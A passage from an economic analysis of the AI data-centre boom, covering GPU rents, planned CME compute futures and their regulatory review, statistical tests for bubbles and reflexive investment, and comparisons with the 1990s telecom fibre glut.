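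Temple 8 argues that rising memory prices make a B200 expensive to replace, so owners should stop thinking of their chips as assets that lose value. High replacement costs do discourage new competitors, but only while customers need more chips than the industry already has. Temple 8's own speed figures show how an older chip could lose its value. A B200 generates about 12,300 tokens a second and an H100 about 3,000, so renting a B200 for $11 an hour is roughly the same value as renting an H100 for $2.68. If competition pushed B200 rents down to the break-even $2.85, an hour on an H100 would be worth about 70 cents, which would leave its owner less than $2,000 a year after running costs.

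H100 rents might not fall that far, because SemiAnalysis finds that the chips are still good value for some training. But current rents depend on a shortage of newer chips, so they could collapse even if demand for AI kept growing.

### Whose money pays the rent

The main objection to using rents as evidence of real demand is that renters may be spending investors' money. SemiAnalysis itself lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer AI developers among the causes of the shortage. A start-up that has just raised $1 billion can outbid other customers for chips before it has sold anything.

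One check is whether a chip's output sells for more than its rent. At Temple 8's speed, a fully loaded H100 generates 10.8 million tokens an hour. With rent at $2.74 an hour, each million tokens costs about 25 cents, or 51 cents if the chip is busy only half the time. A developer that charges more than this can cover the rent from sales, though it also has to pay for research and staff. Larger models generate fewer tokens per chip, so the calculation has to use each model's own speed.

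AI companies can cut token prices without earning less per chip-hour, because newer chips produce more tokens per hour and better software raises output on the same chip. A developer that moves from H100s to B200s gets about four times as many tokens from each chip-hour, so it could cut its prices by 75% and still earn the same amount per hour. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) finds that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, and concludes that AI companies are charging less than their costs by a growing margin, but the two trends alone don't establish this.

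Customer spending gives Phillips stronger evidence. Growth in AI spending slowed sharply in 2026 even as use surged. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, says the heaviest users are slowing their spending most. If rents kept rising while users' payments grew more slowly, developers would have to accept lower margins or use more of their investors' money.

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) quotes an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI computing installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. In June 2026, end users were paying about $175 billion a year for AI, far too little to support that value across every installed chip. Investors need not be covering the whole difference, because many chips improve advertising or other products that already make money.

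Data on who rents would be more direct evidence. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive to demand from customers other than the big AI developers, who mostly sign for four or five years. Rising one-year rents would therefore suggest growing demand from those other customers if the developers stayed out of that market, but in early 2026 the developers were also taking shorter contracts. Neoclouds could resolve this uncertainty by publishing rents separately for customers who pay from their own sales revenue, but they have little reason to.

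The softening in late November may provide a test. Parekh reports that Anthropic was handing back chips, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who told The Information that some start-ups were quietly renting out spare servers. Demand may have weakened, but supply was also growing. Parekh notes that a lot of other computing was coming up for rent, and that new American limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips could free up more.

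SpaceX's 29% cut left its rent far above the estimated cost of supply, so the cut is not yet evidence of a glut. If customers with their own revenue quickly take the returned chips at around $11, the shortage was real. If rents on new contracts fell below about $3 and stayed there, that would be much better evidence that companies had built too much.

### The planned futures contracts

Futures would let companies fix a rent in advance and give analysts a public price for computing up to three years ahead. CME Group, which runs several American futures exchanges, announced contracts on the H100 and B200 chips in August 2026. Its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months and to settle them in cash against indices from Silicon Data, so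 nobody would deliver any computing.

Suppose a start-up needs 64 H100s in March and buys 64 contracts at $2.70 an hour. If the index settles at $3.20, the start-up gains 50 cents on each of 46,720 hours, or $23,360, which offsets its higher rent. The protection works only if the start-up's own rent moves with the index. When two measures of the same chip's rent differ by 79 cents, a company can predict the market correctly and still have a hedge that doesn't cover its higher rent.

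CME Group (2026) gave 5 October as the launch date, pending review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. In its August request for comment, the CFTC said that companies negotiate most rents privately, that prices vary widely, and that a few large suppliers may be able to influence them. American law allows an exchange to list only contracts that traders cannot readily manipulate. The CFTC asked, for instance, how an exchange could stop a cloud company from changing its posted rent, or withholding chips, to move an index.

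In a hypothetical example, a trader holds 20,000 contracts, each of which gains $73 if the index rises by 10 cents. The trader rents 1,000 chips for a month, paying $1 an hour above the going rate for each, or $730,000 extra in total. If these rentals raise the index by 10 cents, the contracts gain $1.46 million, twice the extra rent. The temptation to manipulate the index is stronger when it is cheaper to move and when more contracts are outstanding.

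In September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) reports that CME then agreed to a further 60 days on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Sixty days from 9 November is 8 January, so trading can't begin before early 2027.

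*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people and organisations responded to the CFTC. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the start-up Compute Desk, warned that traders would probably manipulate indices based on short-term rentals, because so few transactions go into them. The warning is reasonable, but Compute Desk has a commercial interest in it. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Compute Desk's plan with Nodal Exchange for rival futures based on its own index. CME's side has conflicts of interest too, since the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and intends to trade contracts that settle against Silicon Data's prices.

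Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, raised a problem closer to self-reinforcing expectations. In a thin market, related companies can trade with one another to give an impression of demand. For example, a cloud company could raise both the price index and its own reported revenue by renting chips at a high price to a developer it partly owns.

It is unclear whether anything similar already trades. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive complained in August that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. In November, 金融界 listed Kalshi and Intercontinental Exchange only as planning such products, and said no public market existed for standard long-term computing futures. The two reports may describe different products.

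### Reading a futures curve

A futures curve is the set of prices for each coming month. Silicon Data has published an estimated curve since April 2026. It shows that long contracts can cost more than renting chips on demand, because some companies will pay extra to guarantee access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An exchange would add prices at which traders had risked money.

An analyst could use such a curve to separate the income an owner can lock in from the income the owner only hopes for. Suppose H100 futures average $2.70 an hour for the first year, $2.10 for the second and $1.60 for the third. If the chip is rented 80% of the time, running costs are $3,000 a year and the buyer requires a 10% annual return, those three years are worth about $30,300 today. If the chip and its share of the data centre cost $45,000, the buyer is relying on about $14,700 of value from after the third year, which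 no futures price covers. The owner still has to find customers, because futures fix the hourly rent but not how many hours the chip is in use.

A falling futures curve would not by itself indicate weak demand. Traders might expect rents to fall because new data centres will open or because better chips will make the H100 obsolete. Comparing the H100 and B200 curves would help distinguish these explanations, since excess computing capacity should lower both curves, while obsolescence should lower the older H100's more.

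Storage ties the futures price of oil to today's price. If a barrel costs $100 today and holding it for a year costs $5 in interest and $4 in storage, the one-year futures price shouldn't go much above $109. At $115, traders could buy oil, store it, sell futures and keep $6 a barrel. Their buying would raise today's price and their selling would lower the futures price until the profit disappeared.

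This trade is impossible with GPU-hours because nobody can buy one in January and deliver it in December. December's futures price could therefore be half or twice January's rent without offering anyone a sure profit. Futures prices are still linked, more weakly, to the rent on long contracts. A company that rents a chip for a year at $2.35 an hour and sells twelve monthly futures at an average of $2.60 can sublet the chip each month and gain up to $2,190. Such trades should keep the one-year rent close to the average of the next twelve futures prices, if the owner allows subletting and the index matches what subtenants pay.

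Electricity is also hard to store, and its futures markets work. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) applies a model that Bessembinder and Lemmon developed for electricity, in which the futures price equals the expected future price plus a risk premium. The premium depends on how much demand varies and how lopsided the price swings are. Suppose everyone expects an H100 to rent for $2.00 an hour a year from now. If renters are worried about a shortage, they might pay $2.20 to fix the price now. If indebted neoclouds are more worried about a glut, they might accept $1.80. An analyst who treated that $1.80 as the market's forecast would underestimate the rental price the market expects.

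In Masters's account of oil, investors' purchases of futures raised the price of physical oil. Computing can't be stored, so speculators who bid up computing futures for 2028 would have little direct effect on today's rent. They could still affect construction, because lenders want to use futures prices to value the chips that borrowers pledge as security. A high price for 2028 would make it easier to borrow for a new data centre, and the extra capacity would then push 2028 rents down. Futures could thus add a step to the feedback loop, but they could also weaken it by letting pessimists bet on lower rents.

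Xing proposes futures on tokens instead of chips. If both existed, the gap between their prices, adjusted for how many tokens a chip generates in an hour, would show the margin traders expect between what AI users pay and what computing costs. This would come closer to measuring fundamentals than chip futures alone. Tokens from different models are not equally useful, though, so a standard token would be even harder to define than a standard GPU-hour.

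### What traders' positions would add

Figures showing which kinds of traders have bought and sold the contracts, like those the CFTC publishes for farm commodities, would help an analyst interpret the futures curve. If neoclouds had sold most of the contracts to financial investors, a low price might reflect the discount that neoclouds accept to protect themselves against falling rental prices. A high price would be better evidence of expected use if the main buyers were AI developers with growing sales than if they were index funds.

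Researchers could also use the figures to test whether investors' purchases came before higher futures prices, and whether those prices came before new loans and chip orders. The figures would include counts of investors' positions, which Masters and Singleton had to estimate for oil.

The trader categories could mislead, because a bank that buys futures might be acting for a hedge fund or for a cloud company. For the same reason, Irwin and Sanders could not cleanly separate index investment in oil. The largest developers might never appear in the data, since they can fix their costs in private contracts. If computing futures start trading in January 2027, researchers won't have a series as long as Irwin and Sanders's 186 weeks until the summer of 2030.

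## Whether share prices drive investment

CME's computing futures have not started trading, but investors have been buying and selling AI companies' shares throughout the boom. Those shares can create reflexive momentum in data centre spending only if rising prices attract buyers who push them up further, and companies invest more when their shares rise. Both conditions are necessary because a share price bubble would not lead to more data centres if managers ignored it, and managers who followed accurate prices would be responding to fundamentals.

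### Testing for explosive prices

Suppose a share is worth $100 on its expected dividends but sells for $110, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The extra $10 earns no dividends, so it has to grow to $11 after one year and $12.10 after two, or nobody has a reason to pay it. An overpriced share therefore has to become more overpriced at a compound rate for as long as investors hold it willingly. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, look for growth of this kind with the regression

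Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + error

y is a measure of price, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends, and Δy is its change since the previous period. The ψ terms allow for short-lived patterns in the changes. If β is zero, y follows a random walk, in which the next change doesn't depend on how high y already is. If β is 0.02 and the other terms are zero, a ratio of 50 tends to rise by 1 in the next month and a ratio of 100 by 2. The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error, and a large positive value is evidence of explosive growth.

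A single regression over twenty years can miss a two-year boom, because the crash afterwards cancels it out. Phillips and colleagues therefore run the regression on every possible stretch of the data above a minimum length and take the largest statistic. With 100 months of prices and a minimum of 19 months, this takes 3,403 regressions. Some of them will produce large values by chance, so the analyst also simulates thousands of random walks, finds the largest statistic in each, and checks whether the one from the actual prices is bigger than 95% of those.

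When applied to American share prices from 1871 to 2010, the method picks out the dotcom boom and the run-up to the 1987 crash. It also picks out the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, which are known for falling prices, so a positive result doesn't always indicate a boom. Phillips and colleagues warn that changing fundamentals can trigger the test, for example when investors start to accept lower returns.

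### What the test finds in AI shares

Several teams have applied tests of this kind to the Nasdaq index and to the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles in the index and in six of the seven companies between December 2022 and January 2025. *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), by the same economists, still found exuberance in most of the seven a year later, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

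Sarkar and Wells (2026) argue in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that an older version of the test finds too many bubbles because it assumes that price swings stay about the same size. When volatility rises, a few large gains can look like explosive growth. For 2022 to 2026, the older test flagged 11 of the 12 large technology and chip companies they studied, while their own version, which allows for changing volatility, flagged six.

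| Study | What it tests | Nasdaq index during the AI boom | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Prices to January 2025 | Explosive | Six of the Magnificent Seven, but not Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | Prices to 2026, allowing for changing volatility | Not explosive | Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron |
| Chen and colleagues | Prices to 2025, after removing estimated fundamentals | Not explosive | Some signs at Tesla and Apple |

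Of the seven companies, the first study clears only Apple, while the third flags only Apple and one other, so the result can depend on the method.

Even the six companies that Sarkar and Wells flagged are weaker evidence than they seem. Their threshold flags about one random walk in ten, so it should flag about one of the 12 companies by chance. They also calculated a range of plausible values for each company's growth coefficient. Only one range consisted entirely of values that imply explosive growth, and it belonged to Micron, which makes memory chips, which really are scarce.

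The dates of the bubbles are also largely inconclusive. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's from November 2023 to September 2024. They date those of Alphabet, TSMC and Micron from September or October 2025, and these had not ended when their data stopped. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown enormously since its supposed bubble ended. Investors in early 2024 may have foreseen that growth, but Nvidia's revenue is other companies' capital spending, so a feedback loop could also have produced it.

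The standard test for bubbles can give a false positive when a new technology arrives. Chen and colleagues simulated share prices in a market where a technology raises dividend growth for a while and then matures, and where investors price shares correctly. The test detected a bubble in 93% of the simulated price histories, and in all of them when it was applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

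The adjustment for technology can hide part of a bubble, possibly a large part, if the boom itself raises technology investment. In the years used to estimate fundamentals, 2006 to 2019, a 10% rise in investment in information technology went with a rise of about 23% in share prices. By this estimate, the Nasdaq was undervalued by an average of about 17% from 2020 to 2025.

Another innocent explanation now looks weaker. In 2009 the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued that new technologies naturally produce a rise and fall in share prices. As the whole economy comes to depend on a technology, investors can no longer diversify away its risks, so they demand higher returns and prices drop. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) shows that this result depends on companies deciding whether to adopt the technology at a date fixed in advance.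 When companies can choose when to adopt, the model doesn't naturally produce bubbles. This criticism doesn't affect the simulations by Chen and colleagues, which rely on faster dividend growth instead.

### Price changes that trigger more price changes

Explosive-root tests detect a pattern in prices but not its cause. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure the feedback itself, with a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and aftershocks. News causes some price changes, and each price change can trigger others as traders react to it. The expected number of price changes per second at time t is

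λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the rate at which news moves the price and the sum covers all earlier price changes, at times tᵢ. Each one makes further changes more likely for a while, and the effect fades at the rate β (which has nothing to do with the β in the regression above). The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further changes that each change triggers directly.

If news causes 300 price changes and n is 0.7, those 300 trigger 210 more, which trigger 147, and so on. The total is 300/(1 − 0.7) = 1,000, of which 700 are reactions to earlier changes. So n is also the share of all price changes caused by earlier ones. The loop gain works the same way, except that its rounds consist of investment and these consist only of trading.

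Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to futures on the S&P 500 share index in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007, which suggests that markets had become much more reflexive.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disagreed. They fitted a similar model to the same futures over two-month periods and let the influence of each price change fade much more slowly. From 1998 to 2011, their estimate of n stayed close to 1, the highest value at which the model is stable.

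To explain the difference, they simulated a market in which n was always 1 but traders reacted faster every year, as real traders did when computers took over. When they applied the 30-minute method to the simulated prices, it gave values below 1 that rose steadily, much like the original result. In the early years, many reactions came more than half an hour after the change that caused them, so the 30-minute window missed them. The apparent rise in reflexivity was therefore probably due to faster trading.

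If n was about 1 in calm years and in crises alike, then finding a value near 1 for AI shares in 2026 would tell us almost nothing about a boom. The values near 1 are also open to question. A simple way to estimate n, in the spirit of *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), is to count price changes in many equal periods and calculate

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

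If the counts average 100 and their variance is about 1,110, n is 0.7. But news also comes in bursts, which raises the variance, so an analyst who assumes news arrives steadily will mistake those bursts for feedback.

*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) describes another way to get a misleading value near 1. In simulations where n was usually 0.65 but briefly jumped to 1.35, the standard method typically estimated n at 0.96, although its true average was 0.79. A usually calm market with brief runaway episodes can therefore look as if it is always close to becoming unstable. The paper presents a method for finding these episodes, but demonstrates it on simulated data and a MERS outbreak, not on share prices.

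A more basic limitation for our purpose is that panics and booms both produce a high branching ratio, n, because Filimonov and Sornette count every price change equally, whatever its size or direction. The ratio measures how much traders react to one another, and shares can be correctly priced on average even when traders react a lot. The change in n for AI shares, compared with other shares traded equally fast, would be more useful than its level.

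### Tobin's q

The second link is the effect of share prices on investment. Economists usually study it with Tobin's q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its buildings and equipment. If a cloud company's data centres would cost $100 billion to replace and investors value the business at $150 billion, q is 1.5. Spending another dollar on data centres then seems to add $1.50 to the company's value, so managers should build until rising construction costs or falling returns eliminate the gain. Caballero's model of speculative growth relies on this link.

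In practice q is a poor guide to mispricing because it combines the real value of a company's assets with investors' mistakes about that value. Suppose data centres that cost $100 billion to build are really worth $120 billion, and investors overvalue them by 25%, which also gives a q of 1.5. A company that invests more when q rises might be responding to the real gain of 20% or to the investors' mistake. q also reflects the average value of a company's existing investment, which can differ from the value of additional investment. Much of Nvidia's market value, for example, comes from its chip designs and software, and another office building would add nothing to those.

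In 1990, Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked whether the stock market was a "sideshow" for investment. According to *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?* (Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman, 2005), they compared how strongly investment responded to share prices and to fundamentals, and concluded that fundamentals mostly drove investment. Later researchers looked for measures of mispricing that don't depend on a company's real opportunities.

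### How much mispriced shares change investment

Gilchrist and colleagues used disagreement. When it is hard to bet against a share, pessimists simply stay away and optimists set the price, so shares that people disagree about should be overpriced. A company can exploit this by selling new shares, which makes investment cheaper. In their model, the yearly return that a new machine has to earn is

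required return = (1 + r)/(1 + s(B − 1)) − (1 − d)

where r is the interest rate, d is depreciation, B is the share price divided by its true value, and s is the fraction of the company that it sells. With r and d both at 10% and no overpricing, the machine has to earn 20% a year. If the shares are 40% too expensive and the company sells 14% of itself, the figure falls to 14.2%. If it sells 7%, the figure is 17%. If it sells nothing, the figure stays at 20% however overpriced the shares are.

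The company also has a reason to limit how many shares it sells, since each sale lowers their price. So a large bubble can persist with little effect on investment.

To test this, Gilchrist and colleagues used data from 1986 to 2000 to measure how much analysts disagreed in their profit forecasts for each company. When disagreement rose, companies sold more shares and invested more, even after allowing for their returns on capital. But disagreement accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in investment, while returns on capital accounted for 48%. Disagreement accounted for 6% of the variation in share sales.

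By this reasoning, a hyperscaler that sells no new shares should ignore a bubble in its own stock. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), propose a reason why it might not. If shareholders like investment in a fashionable field and expect to sell their shares soon, managers can please them by investing too much. In their model, managers accept any project worth at least 1/γ for each dollar it costs, where

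γ = 1 + a × h/(h + p)

Here a is the overpricing, h is the rate at which shareholders sell, and p is the rate at which the overpricing fades. If the shares are 40% too expensive and p is 0.5 a year, managers will spend a dollar on a project worth as little as 79 cents when shareholders hold their shares for one year on average, or 94 cents when they hold for ten.

Polk and Sapienza measured mispricing by how far a company's reported profit not yet received in cash exceeded that company's normal level. Companies that score high on this measure tend to have poor share returns later, which suggests that investors had overvalued them. In nearly 32,000 yearly observations from 1963 to 2000, a score one standard deviation higher went with investment about 7% higher than average, after allowing for q and cash flow. The relation was stronger where shareholders traded more often and where companies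 spent more on research, both of which are true of many technology firms. It also held for companies that had sold no new shares.

The measure is imperfect because it can rise alongside investment without any mispricing. A company that expects strong demand may build factories and also build up inventory, which raises its profit relative to its cash flow.

On Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler capex is rising by $361 billion in 2026, to $777 billion. An effect of 7% would be about $54 billion, or 15% of the rise. The effect could be several times larger in a real bubble, because the mispricing could be several times larger than one standard deviation. More importantly, both studies remove anything that affects all companies in the same year. They can show whether an overpriced company invests more than other companies, but not what happens when investors overvalue a whole industry at once. Polk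 and Sapienza cite one estimate that the Japanese share bubble of 1987 to 1989 raised business investment across the country by 6% to 9%.

### Companies with cash and companies without

The effect of share prices should depend on how much a company needs outside money. Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler found in 2003 that mispricing affects investment by companies that rely on selling shares. *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?* (Campello and Graham, 2007) tested the idea on manufacturers outside the technology industry during the technology bubble of the 1990s. These companies had little to do with the internet, so a rise in their share prices was less likely to reflect new opportunities of their own. Campello and Graham compared manufacturers that found it hard to raise money with those that found it easy. They concluded that high share prices affected companies'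 decisions by making finance easier to get.

We can make a similar comparison among AI companies:

| Type of company | How a fall in share prices could reduce spending | What would suggest a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler with enough cash | Managers cut projects to please shareholders | Smaller budgets while users' payments keep growing as forecast |
| Neocloud that borrows | Lenders charge more or refuse to lend | Cancelled chip orders while customers are still waiting |
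| Model developer that sells shares | The same cash costs a larger stake | Smaller computing contracts while sales are on target |

The last route can have a large effect. At half its May 2026 valuation, Anthropic would have had to sell about 13% of the company instead of 7% to raise the same $65 billion, and might have chosen to raise less and rent fewer chips. Hyperscalers are also becoming more exposed to share prices as their capital spending overtakes their operating cash flow, so an estimate from 2023 or 2024 would understate how much they would react to a fall in share prices today.

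### What happened when share prices fell

The falls in share prices in 2025 don't seem to have reduced the largest companies' budgets. Nvidia's shares dropped 17% on 27 January, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and technology shares fell again in April, when the United States announced new tariffs. On 30 April Meta raised its capex forecast for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion, although its shares were well below their February peak. Meta said that part of the increase came from more expensive hardware, so its plans for new computing grew by less than the forecast did. The April fall is the better test of whether share prices drive investment, because tariffs had little to do with demand for AI, while DeepSeek's model gave companies new information about how much computing AI needs.

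By 10 July 2026 the Magnificent Seven's shares had lagged the S&P 500 by more than 7% since January and an index of chip makers' shares by nearly 80%, according to State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2026). State Street thinks investors preferred companies that receive capex to those that pay for it. If hyperscalers were investing to please shareholders, this should have persuaded them to spend less. Instead their capex accelerated, and Amazon raised its capex forecast for the year by about 10%. Microsoft's forecast fell, but mostly because of its accounting change.

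This is some evidence that share prices have little direct influence on hyperscalers' budgets. It is far from conclusive, because lagging an index is not the same as falling, and companies had already committed to much of the spending. The 2025 price falls were also too short to cut off anyone's funding for long. None of this evidence covers neoclouds and model developers, where the effect should be strongest.

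Chip makers' shares did rise along with capex, as the loop requires. Those gains could still feed back into investment indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier for Nvidia to invest in its own customers, who then buy more chips.

### The pattern a strong loop would leave

A convincing test needs a large and lasting fall in AI shares caused by something outside the industry, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. In March 2026 Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were worth a combined $10.7 trillion or so, based on figures in Sarkar and Wells. A 20% fall would remove about $2.1 trillion. If the four then cut their annual spending by $80 billion, or about 11%, while users' payments grew as forecast, the cut would equal about 3.75 cents per dollar of lost value. If each dollar of spending normally adds $8 to share values, the loop gain through this route is 0.0375 × 8 =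 0.3. A cut of $200 billion would imply a loop gain of about 0.75.

The effect of a fall in share prices would show more clearly in the following year's budgets than in current spending, because companies would still be paying for orders already placed. If share prices drive investment, companies that depend on lenders and new shareholders should cut first and most. If companies with plenty of cash cut just as much, they may know something about demand that outsiders don't, or they may be reacting directly to higher interest rates.

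The size of any later cuts would be even more informative. Cuts by some companies reduce chip makers' revenue and share prices, and if the loop is strong, this makes other companies cut too. After a first cut of $80 billion, a loop gain of 0.3 would lead to a second round of $24 billion and a third of about $7 billion. With a loop gain of 0.75, the second round would be $60 billion and the third $45 billion, even though users were paying as much as expected.

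## Checking the tests on past investment booms

A test deserves little trust for AI if it would have missed earlier overbuilding or wrongly flagged booms that paid off. The American telecom build-out of 1996 to 2002 is a good first case because it also combined expensive equipment, fast-growing use and suppliers who financed their customers. Phone companies and start-ups laid fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light, because they expected internet traffic to grow enormously.

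Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and the Nasdaq index had fallen 76% by 2002 (Wu, 2025, *Caution and Opportunity*). Equipment spending held up longer. In February 2001, the Canadian equipment maker Nortel cut its profit forecast for the year by two thirds, and its shares lost a third of their value in a day (Los Angeles Times, *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*). A useful warning had to be visible before those dates.

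### The growth of internet traffic

In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce report repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traces the claim through another company's paper to the chief scientist of UUNET, one of the largest network operators. The government was therefore relying on a company that benefited if people believed the claim.

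Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the phone company AT&T, measured internet traffic. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, October 1998) put its growth at about 100% a year. The claimed doubling every 100 days would have meant growth of about 1,150% a year. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 2,000-fold from December 1997 to December 2000. It grew about eightfold, according to the estimates in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating it after growth slowed.

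Simple arithmetic refuted a similar claim, that internet traffic doubled every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* applied that rate to the traffic measured at the end of 1994. By the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could manage 28,000 at best, and used them for less than an hour a day. Farber circulated the essay in November 2000 (*Internet Growth*, 2000). Shortly before, the head of Level 3, a network company, had told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of American fibre therefore could not meet demand.

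The 1998 paper also contained what an analyst needed for a good forecast of total demand. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Voice calls took 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and companies' private data lines took the other 45% and were growing by 40%. If all three growth rates continued for four years, total demand would be

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

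times its starting level. Actual growth was about fourfold, according to Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a talk from December 2002. Over the same four years, the length of fibre in the ground grew fivefold and better equipment let each fibre carry up to 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even the capacity that was built would have been too small. The case for building therefore depended almost entirely on one growth rate, which anyone could have checked. Most of the glut came from better equipment rather than extra cable. With 1997 technology, fivefold growth in fibre would have roughly matched fourfold growth in demand. An analyst who counts data centre chips but ignores how much more each new chip can do could underestimate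 the growth in capacity in the same way.

Traffic is a poor measure of what users will pay. Coffman and Odlyzko put American internet revenue in 2000 at under $25 billion, while mobile phone companies took in $49 billion from calls that carried less than a tenth as much data. Token counts have the same weakness as a measure of demand for AI.

*off-topic*, Odlyzko's summary of replies from the engineers' list, reports that veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim about internet traffic growth was false. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful for winning bigger budgets. Managers at AT&T were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so they thought the company was losing market share when it was gaining. This weakens the argument that suppliers know the market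 best and that their willingness to invest is therefore good evidence of demand. The people who know the market may not make the investment decisions, and may have reasons not to tell those who do.

### Loans from equipment makers

Outsiders could see equipment makers' loans to customers at least as early as the traffic figures. In 1998 an executive at Lucent, then a leading American equipment maker, told a conference that suppliers were usually the lender of last resort for start-up wireless carriers, according to RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*. Lucent had a few billion dollars of such loans outstanding. By April 2000, suppliers were selling their loans to other investors to free up cash for more lending, according to IJGlobal's *Inside the vending machine* (2000). Anyone who looked only at the loans still on a supplier's books would therefore have underestimated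 how many of its sales depended on lending.

Suppliers' credit commitments to customers were large by the end of the boom. Lucent committed $5.7 billion in 2000, and Nortel's commitments were $4.1 billion at the end of that year, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel had extended $150 million to NETtel, a carrier that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The best offer for NETtel's assets that December was $21.4 million, so Nortel would have recovered only 14 cents on the dollar even if it had received the full amount.

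But the executive's 1998 warning was about wireless carriers, and demand for mobile phones turned out to be real. By Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, the number of American subscribers rose from 49 million in 1997 to 97 million in 2000, and annual revenue rose from $26 billion to $49 billion. Some of the borrowers may still have failed, but an analyst who treated supplier loans as proof of weak demand would have been wrong about the wireless industry. Such loans should therefore raise suspicion only moderately.

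### Unlit fibre and falling prices

Fibre is "dark" until a company attaches the equipment that sends light through it. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. But a lot of dark fibre was normal. At the end of 1996, AT&T was using only 53% of its long-distance fibre, according to Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, a report for the American telecom regulator. Digging is expensive, so companies lay spare strands while the trench is open and buy the equipment later.

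Analysts also disagreed about what to count as capacity. *Debate rages over fiber glut*, an article in Compound Semiconductor, reports two very different figures. The bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 3% of American fibre capacity was in use, while a TeleChoice study found that demand was at least 70% of supply on 14 of 22 routes. Both could be right if they measured capacity differently. Suppose a carrier owns 100 strands of fibre and uses only ten, installs 40% of the equipment each of those ten could take, and fills 75% of the resulting capacity. It is using 75% of its working capacity but only 3% of what all its fibre could carry. The 75% figure is a better guide to next year's equipment orders, and the 3% figure to how far prices could eventually fall.

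The share of fibre that was dark also overstated how much money was wasted. An analyst quoted in Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* said that lighting a fibre cost 10 to 20 times as much as the fibre itself. If a carrier lays ten strands at $1 each and spends $10 to $20 lighting one of them, 90% of its fibre is idle, but that fibre accounts for only 30% to 45% of its spending. AI companies spend most of their money on chips, which are more like the lighting equipment, so an equally large share of idle chips would be a much worse sign.

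Another proposed test for AI is to see how quickly users fill capacity that opens on a date they did not choose. In May 1998, for example, Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled the capacity of its link to America. Its press release reported afternoon traffic above 80 of the available 90 megabits a second. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On working days, average use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. Some users had been waiting for more capacity, but far fewer than the afternoon peak suggested, so this test should measure average use as well as peak use.

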